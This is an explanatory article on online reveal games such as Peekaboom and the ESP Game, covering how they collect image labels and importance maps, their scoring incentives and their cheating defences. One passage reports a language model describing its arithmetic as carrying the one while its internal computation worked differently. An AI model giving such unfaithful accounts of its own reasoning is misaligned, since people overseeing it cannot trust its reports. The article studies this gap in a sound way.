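# Games that reveal an input step by step, and their use for collecting labels and explanations

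## What is a game that reveals an input step by step?

A reveal game is an online game in which one player uncovers a hidden picture or text piece by piece while another player tries to name what it shows. Researchers build these games to record what people needed to see and in what order. They have used these records to train programs to locate objects in photographs and to compare human vision with machine vision. Researchers might also use such games to collect people's judgements about why an AI model gave a particular output.

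Suppose a photograph shows a car and a dog. One player sees the whole photograph and the word "dog". The other, a stranger playing online, sees a blank screen and a text box. The first player clicks on the dog's ear, and a small circle of the photograph appears on the stranger's screen. The stranger types "cat". The first player then clicks on the muzzle, the stranger types "dog", both players score, and they swap roles for the next picture. The first player leaves the car covered because revealing it would waste time. The car and the dog come from *Peekaboom* (von Ahn, Liu and Blum, 2006), which describes an early game of this kind.

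The revealer is the player who chooses what to uncover. The guesser sees only the uncovered parts and tries to name the answer. A program can play either role. Exposure is the share of the input, or the number of parts, visible when the guesser first answers correctly. In the round above, the exposure was two circles.

Besides the exposure, a finished round records where the revealer clicked, in what order, and the wrong guesses made along the way. The order is useful because, as von Ahn and colleagues observed, revealers typically open the most telling part first, such as a dog's face before its legs. A wrong guess of "cat" after one circle, followed by "dog" after two, suggests that the second circle showed what distinguishes the two animals. If many pairs of players give up on a picture, either the picture is poor or the word does not fit it.

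### Human computation and the ESP Game

Reveal games are one branch of human computation, which Law and von Ahn define in *Human Computation* as computation that people carry out. By computation they mean turning an input into an output by following an explicit, finite set of instructions. Labelling a photograph counts, but lending an idle home computer to a search for extraterrestrial signals does not, because the machine does the work. The practice is older than electronic computers. Three astronomers worked out the path of Halley's Comet in 1758, and a project to compile mathematical tables employed more than 450 people in 1938. To catch mistakes, such projects sometimes had two people do the same calculation independently and a third compare the results.

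A human computation game, or game with a purpose, is a game whose ordinary play produces useful data. The first was the ESP Game. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes its rules. The server pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same image. They cannot communicate. They score and move on to the next image once both have typed the same word, though not necessarily at the same moment. They have two and a half minutes to get through up to fifteen images. The image is all they have in common, so a word about it is the easiest to match, even though nobody tells them to describe it. The matched word becomes a label. Requiring two players to agree independently is a safeguard much like the one the table-makers used. When the image is shown again, it comes with taboo words, which are labels from earlier matches that players may no longer type.

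On average, a pair of players produced 3.89 labels per minute. In four months of 2003, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. To test the labels' quality, von Ahn and Dabbish showed twenty of the images, each with its first six labels, to fifteen people who had never played the game. On average, these raters said they would use about five of the six labels to describe the image to someone who could not see it, and they judged fewer than 2% of the labels irrelevant. The twenty images came from a pool of about a thousand that already had more than five labels, so the test is weaker evidence for images on which players struggle to agree. The scoring also favours obvious words over informative ones, which the taboo words are meant to counter.

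### Three templates

Designers sort these games into three templates by what the players receive and how they win. The ESP Game is an output-agreement game, in which both players get the same input and win by producing the same output.

Law and von Ahn introduced the input-agreement game in *Input-Agreement*. Each of two players gets an object that may or may not be the same as the other's. They describe their objects to each other and win only if both decide correctly whether the objects match, so a false or vague description hurts both players' chances. TagATune works this way with sound clips, and the descriptions become tags for the music.

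In an inversion-problem game, one player holds an input and sends clues, and the other must guess the input from them. In the game Verbosity, for example, a player who holds the word "milk" might send the clue "it is white" to help their partner guess the word.

A reveal game is an inversion problem in which the clues are pieces of the input itself. Write $x$ for the picture, $w$ for the word, $S$ for the set of parts the revealer has opened and $x_S$ for what the guesser can see. If $g$ stands for the guesser, who turns a partial picture into a word, the round ends when

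$$g(x_S) = w.$$

Unless the guess was lucky, a win shows that the revealed parts were enough for this guesser to identify the word without seeing the rest. That success is evidence that the label is right, whereas the ESP Game has to rely on a second person's opinion.

However, the area open when the guesser succeeds may be sufficient to guess the word without all of it being necessary, so Von Ahn and colleagues go too far in describing it as "precisely" enough. The exposure is too high if a useless patch was opened or the guesser typed slowly, and too low if the guesser got lucky after a string of wrong guesses. A single round is therefore of little use on its own, but repeating the picture with many pairs of players evens out most of these accidents.

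Designers judge how productive a game is with two quantities and their product. Throughput is the average number of pieces of data a player produces per hour. Average lifetime play is the total time a person spends on the game, averaged over everyone who has played it. Their product is the expected contribution, the amount of data a designer can expect from one new player.

The throughput usually given for the ESP Game, 233 labels per player-hour, looks like a mistake. It is 3.89 multiplied by 60, and 3.89 was the number of labels per minute for a pair of players. Divided between two people, the rate is about 117 labels per player-hour. With an average lifetime play of 91 minutes, the expected contribution is then about 177 labels per player instead of 353. Von Ahn and Dabbish estimated that 5,000 people playing around the clock could label 425 million images in 31 days, which is consistent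 only with a rate of 233 per pair.

Even when calculated correctly, expected contribution doesn't account for the quality of the data or what counts as a "piece of data". The ESP Game originally accepted a label after a single match, whereas a usable map of a picture needs several rounds. Comparing the two games by this number alone would be misleading.

### Labels, importance maps and explanations

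A label records what is in the input. An importance map shows how often people revealed each part of the input as useful for recognising it. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) gives a simple recipe, using a reveal game called Clicktionary in which the guesser starts from a blank image. For each pixel, the researchers counted the patches that a pair had opened over it, and then averaged across pairs:

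$$M(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i(p),$$

where $b_i(p)$ is the number of patches that pair $i$ opened over pixel $p$, and $n$ is the number of pairs.

In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps from ClickMe, a successor to Clicktionary, pick out what people need or only what revealers believe they need. They flashed pictures at 120 people, who had about half a second to decide whether each one contained an animal. Half the group saw only the pixels that ranked highest on the ClickMe maps. The other half saw only the pixels that ranked highest on maps of where people's attention goes when they look at a picture with no task in mind. Accuracy reached its ceiling when 6% of the picture was visible with the ClickMe maps, but only when the whole picture was visible with the attention maps. So the revealers' choices did contain the information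 that other people use, at least for telling animals from everything else, which is easier than naming the animal.

An importance map records which parts of a picture people rely on, so it cannot explain why a model gave a particular output. Even a good model may rely on different parts. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) compared ClickMe maps with maps computed from image-recognition networks and found that the more accurate a network was, the less its map tended to match the human one. Blurring the maps to a coarser scale did not remove this trade-off.

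The maps on the network's side of that comparison are saliency maps. A saliency map is computed from a model and scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. (Vision scientists use the same phrase for maps of what catches a viewer's eye, such as the attention maps in the animal experiment.) Methods differ in how they arrive at the scores. In layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used, the program works backwards through the model and divides the output $f(x)$ among the pixels, so that the pixel scores $R_p$ add up to it:

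$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that had been trained on a standard collection of photographs and was very good at recognizing horses. On some horse pictures, the high scores were in the lower left corner, far from the horse, on a small line of text giving the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. Because a saliency map can be wrong about the model, they tested whether the tag mattered. Removing it made the classifier much less confident that the picture showed a horse, and pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

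People would expect to hear that the model originally answered correctly because it recognised the horse and its rider, but the right explanation is the sillier-sounding one, that it responded to the tag in the corner. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model really reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, and give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and wrongly believes that the attached reasons produced it.

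Players of a reveal game who got that photograph and the word "horse" would presumably uncover the horse. A thousand careful rounds would produce an excellent importance map, but anyone who mistook it for an explanation of the classifier would become more confident in a wrong account of how the classifier works.

The same gap appears when a model explains itself in words. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers had the company's model Claude add 36 and 59. Asked how it got 95, Claude described the standard school method of carrying the one. Inside the model, the researchers found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. Their tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so this account is incomplete, but it is hard to reconcile with carrying the one.

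An explanation can be incomplete and still be faithful. Every explanation simplifies, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a faithful explanation must identify every factor that causally mattered and correctly describe how those factors relate, but may omit the rest of the computation.

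Deciding who should judge the explanations is the difficult part of collecting them through a game. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, since people who understood the model that well would not need one. Their verdicts measure plausibility instead. Agreement between two strangers is decent evidence that a picture shows a dog, but not that a program labelled it "dog" for the reason the strangers have in mind. People can still help by predicting the model's behaviour instead of rating its reasons. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that should make an observer better at predicting what the model does on similar inputs. In the Ferrari example, an observer who believed the model relied on the horse and rider would have wrongly predicted "car", while one who knew about the source tag could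 have predicted the actual result.

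## How did Peekaboom turn guesses into object locations?

Von Ahn and colleagues built Peekaboom to find out where objects are in photographs. The ESP Game had by then produced millions of labels, but the label "dog" does not show where in the photograph the dog is. Programs that learn to find objects need examples with the locations marked. In 2006 people had to mark them by hand, and existing collections held at most a few thousand pictures. Peekaboom took its pictures and words from the ESP Game and added the locations.

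### A round of the game

The revealer is called Boom and the guesser is called Peek. Each click by Boom reveals a circle with a 20-pixel radius. Peek can type any number of guesses, and Boom sees them all and can mark them "hot" or "cold". The players have four minutes to get through as many pictures as they can.

Opening circles sometimes doesn't give Peek enough information to guess the word. Suppose the picture shows an elephant and the word is "trunk". Once the trunk and part of the head are visible, "elephant", "tusk" and "ear" are all reasonable guesses. Boom can then right-click on the trunk to send a "ping", a ripple that appears at that spot on Peek's screen. Boom can also press a hint button to tell Peek whether the word names something in the picture, names something related that isn't in it, appears as text in the picture, or is a verb. If a word is too hard, the pair can pass.

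Both players get 50 points for a correct guess, and 25 more if Boom used a hint. The designers rewarded hints, which many games deduct points for, because the hints are useful data. Marking guesses hot or cold earns no points, and passing does not change the score.

After every four correct guesses, the pair plays a bonus round. Both players see the same picture and an instruction such as "click on the car", and they have five seconds to click in the same places. Each click earns up to 10 points depending on how close it is to the partner's, to a maximum of 150 for the round. This is an output-agreement game like the ESP Game, but with clicks instead of words. If the object isn't in the picture, the players can pass before they start clicking and get 25 points each. A pass therefore indicates that the object is missing. Von Ahn and colleagues left the bonus clicks out of their evaluation.

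When an odd number of people were online, one of them played with a program that replayed recorded games. Peekaboom also had several defences against partners who tried to cheat together.

### What each action records

A single round produces several kinds of data, and they are evidence of different things.

| What the players do | What the server stores | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Boom clicks until Peek guesses the word | The area open at that moment | A region sufficient for the guess |
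| Boom decides where to click first | The order of the clicks | Which parts are most telling |
| Boom pings a spot | The position of the ping | A point inside the object |
| Boom presses a hint button | The type of hint | How the word relates to the picture |
| Many pairs pass without trying | The passes | A poor picture, or a word that does not fit it |

The hints show how a word relates to its picture, which ESP labels don't record. If a picture labeled "dog" shows only a lead and a bowl, a box around the "dog" is meaningless. With the hints, the researchers can remove such words before they calculate any locations, and can handle text separately.

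### From clicks to a box

As a demonstration, von Ahn and colleagues used the data to draw bounding boxes, which are upright rectangles that fit tightly around an object. Their method uses only the revealed areas and ignores the pings and the order of the clicks.

For each round $k$ on a given picture and word, let $r_k(p)$ be 1 if Boom opened pixel $p$ and 0 if not. Adding up the $n$ rounds gives

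$$N(p) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k(p),$$

the number of rounds in which someone opened that pixel. Apart from the missing division by $n$, this is an importance map. The program keeps the pixels with $N(p) \geq 2$, groups them into clusters, and draws a box through the leftmost, rightmost, top and bottom points of each cluster.

Take a picture four cells high and six wide, where each cell stands for a block of pixels. A dog fills the square from row 2 to row 4 and from column 2 to column 4, with its legs in row 4. Three pairs play the word "dog":

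$$
\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&0&0&0\\0&1&1&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0&0\end{bmatrix}
+
\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&0&0&0\\0&1&1&0&0&0\\0&0&1&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0&0\end{bmatrix}
+
\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&0&0&1\\0&0&1&0&0&0\\0&0&1&1&0&0\\0&0&0&1&0&0\end{bmatrix}
=
\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&0&0&1\\0&2&3&0&0&0\\0&0&3&2&0&0\\0&0&0&1&0&0\end{bmatrix}
$$

Four cells have a count of two or more, and they touch, so they form one cluster. Its box runs from column 2 to column 4 and covers rows 2 and 3, which makes six cells. The box includes two cells that nobody opened, which lie between cells that people did open. It excludes the stray click in the top right corner because only one pair made it. Unfortunately, it excludes the dog's legs for the same reason. Keeping every cell that anyone opened would have included the legs, but it would also have created a second box around the stray corner.

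A word can have more than one box. For "eyes", the program often found two clusters and drew a box around each eye.

The threshold stays at two however many pairs play. Three rounds are too few to show the problem with this, but after a hundred rounds, a patch of background is kept if just two careless players revealed it. The boxes will therefore tend to grow as rounds accumulate. Requiring each patch to be revealed in a fixed share of the rounds would avoid this.

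Von Ahn and colleagues also used the pings to place a pointer on each object. They picked one ping at random, which works better than averaging because the average of pings on two eyes can land on the bridge of the nose.

### How much people played

Peekaboom opened to the public on 1 August 2005. Over the next month, 14,153 people, counted by user name, completed 1,122,998 successful rounds. More than 90% of these people played on more than one day. Everyone on the list of top scorers had played over 800 four-minute sessions, or more than 53 hours.

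Players got through 8.7 pictures per session on average. An hour holds fifteen sessions, and each round takes two people, so the throughput is

$$\frac{8.7 \times 15}{2} \approx 65$$

rounds per player-hour. If the 8.7 includes pictures that players passed on, the number of successful rounds is somewhat lower. Von Ahn and colleagues calculated that the average person played for about 73 minutes during the month, not counting time spent waiting for a partner. At 65 rounds per hour, that comes to about 79 rounds per person.

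At 65 rounds per player-hour, each round used about 55 seconds of human time. A box needs at least two rounds, or about 110 seconds, which is slower than drawing one by hand. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues, 2017) reports that drawing and checking one good box usually takes about 35 seconds. Its method reduced this to 7 seconds by having paid workers click on the object's top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points, the same four extremes that Peekaboom's program looks for in each cluster. Peekaboom's advantages were that its players were unpaid and that their rounds also produced data that a box does not contain.

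It is less clear why they kept playing. The site gave players ranks, from "Fresh Meat" to "Godfather". Von Ahn and colleagues found that 47% of account holders had scores within 5,000 points of a rank boundary, although less than 2% of possible scores are that close to one. They concluded that many people played to reach the next rank. That may be true, but the comparison would support it only if scores were spread evenly, and most players are bound to have low scores. Someone who played the average number of pictures would have earned between about 8,000 and 18,000 points, depending on hints and bonus rounds. The lowest boundary was at 15,000, so many players could have finished near it without caring about ranks.

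### How accurate the locations were

To test the boxes, von Ahn and colleagues picked 50 pictures at random from those that at least two pairs had played successfully. In every one, the word was a noun that referred to a single object. Four volunteers drew a box around the object in each picture, and the researchers chose one of the four boxes at random to compare with Peekaboom's. They measured how well two boxes $A$ and $B$ matched with the formula

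$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)},$$

which divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't touch score 0. In the example with the dog, the program's box covers six cells, all inside the nine that the dog fills, so the overlap is $6/9$, or about 0.67.

The average overlap across the 50 pictures was 0.754, with a standard deviation of 0.109, and the lowest was 0.552. A box of exactly the right size scores about 0.75 if it is shifted sideways by 14% of its width.

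Von Ahn and colleagues concluded that the game's boxes were very close to the volunteers'. Judging this requires knowing how close the volunteers' boxes were to each other, since two people never draw quite the same box. The researchers could have calculated this from their 200 hand-drawn boxes but did not report it. For comparison, in the recent *ChildGaze* dataset (Penchala, Kontham and colleagues, 2026), two people independently drew boxes around faces and hands in videos of children playing. Their boxes had an average overlap of 0.808 by the same formula. Peekaboom's 0.754 is slightly lower, although faces and hands in a video may be easier or harder to box than the objects in Peekaboom's pictures.

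The formula, usually called IoU (for "intersection over union"), also doesn't distinguish boxes that are too small from boxes that are too large. A box that covers only half of an object's area scores 0.5, and so does a box drawn around the object with twice its area. The title of *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error* (2022) suggests that people's judgments of boxes differ from these scores. The distinction matters for a reveal game, because players who open as little as they can should tend to produce boxes that are too small. The average of 0.754 does not show whether Peekaboom's boxes were too small.

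Fifty pictures are enough to estimate the average precisely for pictures of this kind, since the standard error is only about 0.015. The bigger limitation is that the researchers left out verbs, text, words like "eyes" that refer to two things, and pictures on which fewer than two pairs had succeeded. Groups would probably be hardest, because if a picture shows five dogs, Boom has to uncover only one, and the other four may never get a box.

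The pointers were even more accurate. For another 50 pictures, chosen in the same way, three raters judged whether each pointer was inside the object, with instructions that "near" did not count. All three said that every pointer was inside. This is a strong result, but it doesn't rule out occasional misses. If one pointer in twenty missed, a sample of fifty would still contain no misses about 8% of the time. Placing a point inside an object is also much easier than finding its edges.

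Von Ahn and colleagues did not train a program on Peekaboom's data, so neither test shows that the data would make a program better at finding objects. They relied on earlier work showing that location data is useful for this.

### Sufficient and necessary regions

The area open after a correct guess was sufficient for that guess, but it may not have been necessary.

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define both terms for programs that label pictures. A set of pixels is sufficient if the program still gives the same label when everything else is masked. It is necessary if the label changes when those pixels are masked and everything else stays visible. The definitions carry over to a human guesser. Using $g$ for the guesser and $w$ for the word as before, and writing $P$ for all the pixels in the picture, a region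 $S$ is

$$\text{sufficient if } g(x_S) = w, \qquad \text{necessary if } g(x_{P \setminus S}) \neq w.$$

A successful round of Peekaboom shows that the revealed region is enough to recognise the object, but not that the region is necessary. Peek never sees, for example, a dog with only its face covered, which most people would still recognise as a dog. Image-recognition networks behave similarly. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes pictures in which one small patch was enough for a network to recognise the object, yet removing that patch did not make the network less confident because it could use other cues.

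If a region is sufficient but not necessary, some other region would have worked too. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) looks for the smallest sets of regions that preserve at least 90% of a network's original score when the rest of the picture is blurred, and often finds several such sets in a single picture.

The best evidence for human viewers comes from *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision*, by Ullman, Assif and colleagues. They cut ten greyscale photographs into 3,553 patches of various sizes and resolutions and showed them online to about 14,000 people. Each person saw at most one patch from any photograph, so earlier patches couldn't help them. When people recognised a patch, the researchers tested five slightly reduced versions of it, either cropped or less sharp. They called the patch minimal if fewer than half the viewers recognised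 each of these versions. Each photograph contained about fifteen minimal patches on average, in different places and of different sizes. A Boom who revealed any one of them would have had a good chance of winning.

A high count on an importance map means that people chose that part and it helped, but a low count may only mean that rounds ended before anyone needed it. If every Boom starts with a dog's face and every Peek guesses the word from it, the dog's body will have a count of zero, even if the body would have worked just as well.

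Ullman and colleagues also found that recognition breaks down abruptly. The share of people who recognised the object was, on average, 57 percentage points lower for the worst of a minimal patch's five reduced versions than for the patch itself. One more or one fewer circle can therefore decide a round, and the last circle before a correct guess deserves particular attention, unless Peek was just slow to type.

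A region can be sufficient for a correct guess without covering the whole object. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) calls Peekaboom's regions "locally discriminative", meaning that they contain the parts that distinguish an object from other things, such as a dog's muzzle but perhaps not its flank. It is therefore a little surprising that the boxes matched whole objects as well as they did. This is probably because different pairs revealed different parts, and because a circle 40 pixels across covers much of a small object. Both effects would be weaker for a large animal that fills the frame. Von Ahn and colleagues also suggested ranking image-search results by how much of each picture Boom had to reveal, which they took as a measure of how much of the picture the object fills. But a close-up of a dog would then rank low, because one circle is enough to identify it.

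The region can also extend beyond the object. Von Ahn and colleagues describe two street scenes that contain the same blurry shape, rotated by 90 degrees. The shape is a car in one scene and a pedestrian in the other, and only the surroundings show which, so Boom has to reveal some of the street. If two pairs reveal the same bit of street, the box program will count it as part of the car.

Revealing more of a picture can turn a correct guess into a wrong one. Kelly and Chockler show a picture of a ladybird that a network identified correctly from a small set of pixels. When they added a few more pixels from the same picture, the answer changed to a young newt. People are harder to confuse than that, but the same thing can happen to Peek. If the word is "trunk", Peek may guess it from a close-up of the trunk but guess "elephant" on seeing the whole animal.

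## Which rules make careful play the winning strategy?

In Peekaboom, a correct guess earns the same points whether Boom has opened one circle or thirty. Only time pressure gives Boom a reason to reveal little and Peek a reason to answer early. Under other scoring rules, the same two people would treat the same picture differently and the recorded exposure would change, so interpreting an exposure requires knowing what the players were trying to maximise.

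### When to answer

Take a simpler reveal game with one guess per picture. A wrong guess earns nothing, and a right one earns fewer points the more of the picture is visible. Write $r$ for the exposure, $p(r)$ for the guesser's chance of being right at that exposure and $s(r)$ for the points on offer. A guesser who wants the highest average score should answer when the product $p(r)\,s(r)$ is largest. With $s(r) = 100(1-r)$ and some plausible chances, the choice looks like this:

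| Exposure $r$ | Chance of being right $p(r)$ | Points on offer $s(r)$ | Average score $p(r)\,s(r)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | 95 | 19 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 90 | 45 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 80 | 64 |
| 40% | 0.95 | 60 | 57 |

The player should answer at 20%. Waiting from 10% to 20% raises the chance of being right by 60% and costs only 11% of the points. Waiting from 20% to 40% raises the chance by 19% and costs 25% of the points. If both curves are smooth, the best moment comes when the two rates are equal:

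$$\frac{p'(r)}{p(r)} = -\frac{s'(r)}{s(r)}.$$

A player who names the dog at 20% exposure may well have had the right word in mind at 10% and waited because being surer was worth more than ten points. An exposure of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the player needed that much of the picture to recognise the dog.

If a wrong guess loses the player 100 points, the average scores become −61, −5, 44 and 52, and the best strategy is to wait until 40% of the picture is visible. The same strategy is best for any penalty above about 47 points. The player recognizes pictures as well as before, but the recorded exposure has doubled. Exposures from games with different penalties are therefore not comparable, and even within one game a cautious player will have higher exposures than a bold one.

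If wrong guesses carry no penalty, as in Peekaboom, players have no reason to wait. Suppose a hundred players guess at every step, and anyone who would name the object at one exposure would also name it at any higher one. Then 20 finish at 5%, 30 at 10%, 30 at 20% and 15 at 40%, and five need more. Their average score is at least 79 points, compared with 64 for players who get one guess. The exposure at which a player finishes now shows when the right word first appeared among their guesses, whether or not they believed it. This is closer to the moment of recognition than under a one-guess rule, but it depends more on luck. The list of wrong guesses helps show how much, because a player who typed "cat" and then "dog" was probably less lucky than one who typed twenty animals.

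Multiple-choice answers add another kind of luck. A player who guesses blindly among four buttons is right a quarter of the time. If 80% of players recognise the object and the rest guess, 85% will answer correctly. A researcher can correct for this over many rounds but not in a single one. If wrong answers also carry no penalty, the best strategy is to press all four buttons while the screen is still blank, which earns 100 points at an exposure of zero. The options also affect how much a player needs to see. A patch of fur is enough to pick "dog" from a list with "car", "ship" and "house", but not from one with "wolf", "fox" and "coyote".

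The revealer shares the score and should open whichever part raises $p(r)$ most for its size. A score $s(r)$ that falls as $r$ grows rewards this directly. Von Ahn and colleagues argued that Peekaboom also gives Boom an incentive to open only what Peek needs, but this holds only if extra clicks slow the game down. Clicking is faster than typing, so Boom loses no time by opening five more circles while Peek types a guess.

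### Why players who must agree choose common words

Unlike in a reveal game, where the answer is fixed, players in the ESP Game choose the answer themselves, so they can win by choosing an easy one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) works out what two sensible players would do.

In the model, each picture has a list of relevant words, which both players would rank in the same order from common to rare. Each player first decides how hard to think, without the other seeing the choice. A player who makes little effort thinks of a certain number of words from the common end of the list, while one who makes more effort thinks of the same number from the whole list, though common words still come to mind more readily. The players then choose the order in which to type their words. Because they are trying to get through fifteen pictures against the clock, they care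 only about matching early, not about which word they match on.

Suppose the list is "dog", "brown" and "spaniel", with frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each player thinks of two of them. A partner who types the more common word first will start with "dog" 92% of the time, with "brown" 8% of the time and never with "spaniel". A player who has thought of "dog" and "spaniel" therefore has a 92% chance of an immediate match by starting with "dog", and no chance by starting with "spaniel". Starting with the more common word is the best bet, but it doesn't always turn out best, because a player with "dog" and "brown" would do better to start with "brown" if the partner has "brown" and "spaniel".

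Jain and Parkes proved that the same reasoning works in general. If both players make little effort and type their words from common to rare, neither can do better by changing strategy alone (a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium). This holds however strongly the players prefer an early match to a late one, and for any word frequencies unless all the words are equally common. Making little effort is the best reply even to a partner who is thinking hard, because the common words are still the most likely matches. They did not have to assume that thinking is tiring, and that assumption would only strengthen the result.

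However, their analysis assumes that every word on the list is relevant to the picture, so it explains why players type "dog" instead of "spaniel", but not why they type "dog" instead of "a". If everyone typed "a" for every picture, nobody could do better by describing the picture.

Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, showed how predictable the labels were in practice. They studied Google's version of the game, Google Image Labeler. Of the 496 pictures with the label "guy", 81% also had the label "man", and more than a tenth of all taboo words were colours. Robertson and colleagues then wrote a program that played with human partners without looking at the picture. It used only the taboo words. If $T$ is the set of taboo words on a picture, the program scored each possible next word $t$ by

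$$P(t \mid T) \propto P(t) \prod_{u \in T} P(u \mid t),$$

which multiplies how common $t$ is as a label by how often each taboo word $u$ appears before it on other pictures. (They also smoothed the second factor, so that a pair of words that had never appeared together did not get a probability of zero.) Given the taboo words "car" and "suv", the program typed "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck", and matched on "truck".

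In 205 games, the program matched its partner on 69% of 1,335 pictures, and on 81% of the 1,105 pictures that had at least one taboo word. These figures imply that it matched on only about one in ten of the other 230. The program was getting its clues from the taboo words, which were meant to push players towards new descriptions but also let a player work out what a picture showed without looking at it.

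The matched labels were correct, since a person who could see the picture had typed each one, but they added little that a computer couldn't have worked out from the earlier labels. Robertson and colleagues measured how surprising each word was as $-\log_2 P(t \mid T)$, in bits, where each extra bit means the word was half as likely. The first word a player typed for a picture carried 8.7 bits on average, and words from the fifth onwards carried 11.7, which makes them about an eighth as likely. Players did think of more informative words, but typed them late, as Jain and Parkes would expect. The program's matches usually came on the partner's second or third word, and a match ends play on that picture.

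The obvious remedy is to award more points for rare words. Jain and Parkes showed that if players care only about how rare the matched word is, typing rare words first becomes an equilibrium. Thinking hard also becomes an equilibrium if word frequencies fall off roughly as they do in English and each rarer word is worth either a fixed number of points more than the last or at least twice as many. But this result assumes that players no longer care about time, and the designer has to know in advance which words belong on the list. Jain and Parkes suggest awarding provisional points and adjusting them as more people play.

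Google had already tried a mild version, awarding 50 to 150 points per match depending on how specific the word was. Robertson and colleagues tested whether this changed the best way to play. When their program aimed for the most points instead of the most matches, it still started with the same word in 95% of cases. The bonus was too small, or too loosely tied to how predictable a word was. They proposed awarding points in proportion to how surprising a word was, or delaying matches on common words, so that "frigate bird" could match at once but "black" only after ten seconds. They did not test either rule with players.

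### Taboo words and a third player

Taboo words address the same problem by ruling out the easy answers, their plurals, and any phrase that contains them. Von Ahn and Dabbish also described but did not use a stricter rule, under which a word would become a label and a taboo word only after several pairs had agreed on it.

Taboo words guarantee that a picture's labels differ, but not that each one adds much information. In the Google data, the first label on a picture carried 9.2 bits of information and the fifth only 7.5, given the labels before it. Part of the reason may be that seeing the taboo words influences what players type. Bodoff and Vaknin (2013), in *Don't Look Here*, tested this with forty volunteers and fifteen pictures. Half saw the taboo words as usual, while the other half had the same words forbidden but learned that a word was taboo only if they typed it.

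Bodoff and Vaknin scored how close words were in meaning, using a standard measure that gives "dog" and "animal" 0.76. Players typed words slightly closer to the taboo words when these were visible (0.21) than when they were hidden (0.18). The pictures' final sets of labels were also less varied when the taboo words were visible, with an average similarity of 0.24 against 0.17. Seeing "dog" may bring "animal" to mind. Players may also type words near the taboo words on purpose, because they expect their partner to do the same, and the two explanations can't be separated in this experiment. The experiment also doesn't show that taboo words reduce variety overall, since both groups had them. It suggests that hiding them is better, which would also have removed the clues that Robertson's program used.

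*KissKissBan* (Ho, Chang and colleagues, 2009) adds a third player, the blocker, to rule out easy answers. The blocker has seven seconds to list words that the other two players, the couple, are likely to use. The couple, who can't see the list, then have thirty seconds to match on a word that isn't on it. Typing a blocked word reduces their remaining time, and if they run out, the blocker wins. The blocker also protects the game against collusion, because if a couple agreed to type "a" for every picture, a blocker would soon list "a".

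In Ho and colleagues' comparison, KissKissBan produced an average of 11.54 distinct labels, and their copy of the ESP Game produced 6.56. But the copy had no taboo words, as Siu (2021) points out in *Design and Evaluation of Intelligent Reward Structures in Human Computation Games*. The comparison therefore shows that a game with a blocker produces more distinct labels than one with neither a blocker nor a taboo list, but not that a blocker works better than a taboo list. Ho and colleagues also surveyed 17 people, who found KissKissBan fun, but they did not ask anyone about the copy of the ESP Game.

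Reveal games also have an easy answer, since every revealer can open the dog's face first. A designer could adapt the taboo rule by covering the patches that earlier pairs relied on, so that each new pair would have to find another region sufficient to identify the dog.

### How Peekaboom kept cheats apart

All this assumes that the players can't talk to each other. If Boom can tell Peek the word by phone, Peek can type it after a single click anywhere, and the record will make it look as if a patch of sky is enough to recognise a dog. Von Ahn and colleagues thought most people wanted to play honestly. When they tested the game in a room of children aged 9 to 13, the children covered the word with their hands so nobody else could see it. The researchers still built in five defences against cheating.

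Peekaboom's server holds arriving players until the next ten-second mark and then pairs everyone who is waiting at random. This is meant to stop two friends from getting each other by clicking "start" at the same time, but it works only if many people are waiting. Playing times from the game's first month imply an average of only about 23 people playing at once. If they rejoined the queue after every four-minute session, roughly one person joined it in each ten-second interval. The queue will have been longer at busy times, but at quiet times two friends who clicked together had a good chance of being paired.

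The server also refuses to pair players whose internet addresses are the same or similar. This stops one person from playing both roles in two windows and keeps most people in the same room from being paired, but friends in different cities can still be paired.

The server mixes in seed images, for which the researchers have checked the answers by hand. Players who repeatedly fail to click on the object as Boom, or to name it as Peek, go on a blacklist, and the researchers discard their data. This catches people who click carelessly or maliciously, and programs that click at random. Von Ahn and colleagues argued that no program could pass, almost by definition, but that was true only while programs could not recognise everyday objects. Seed images are less effective against two players who collude. If Boom clicks on the dog while telling Peek the word, both pass the check, even though the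 exposure is false.

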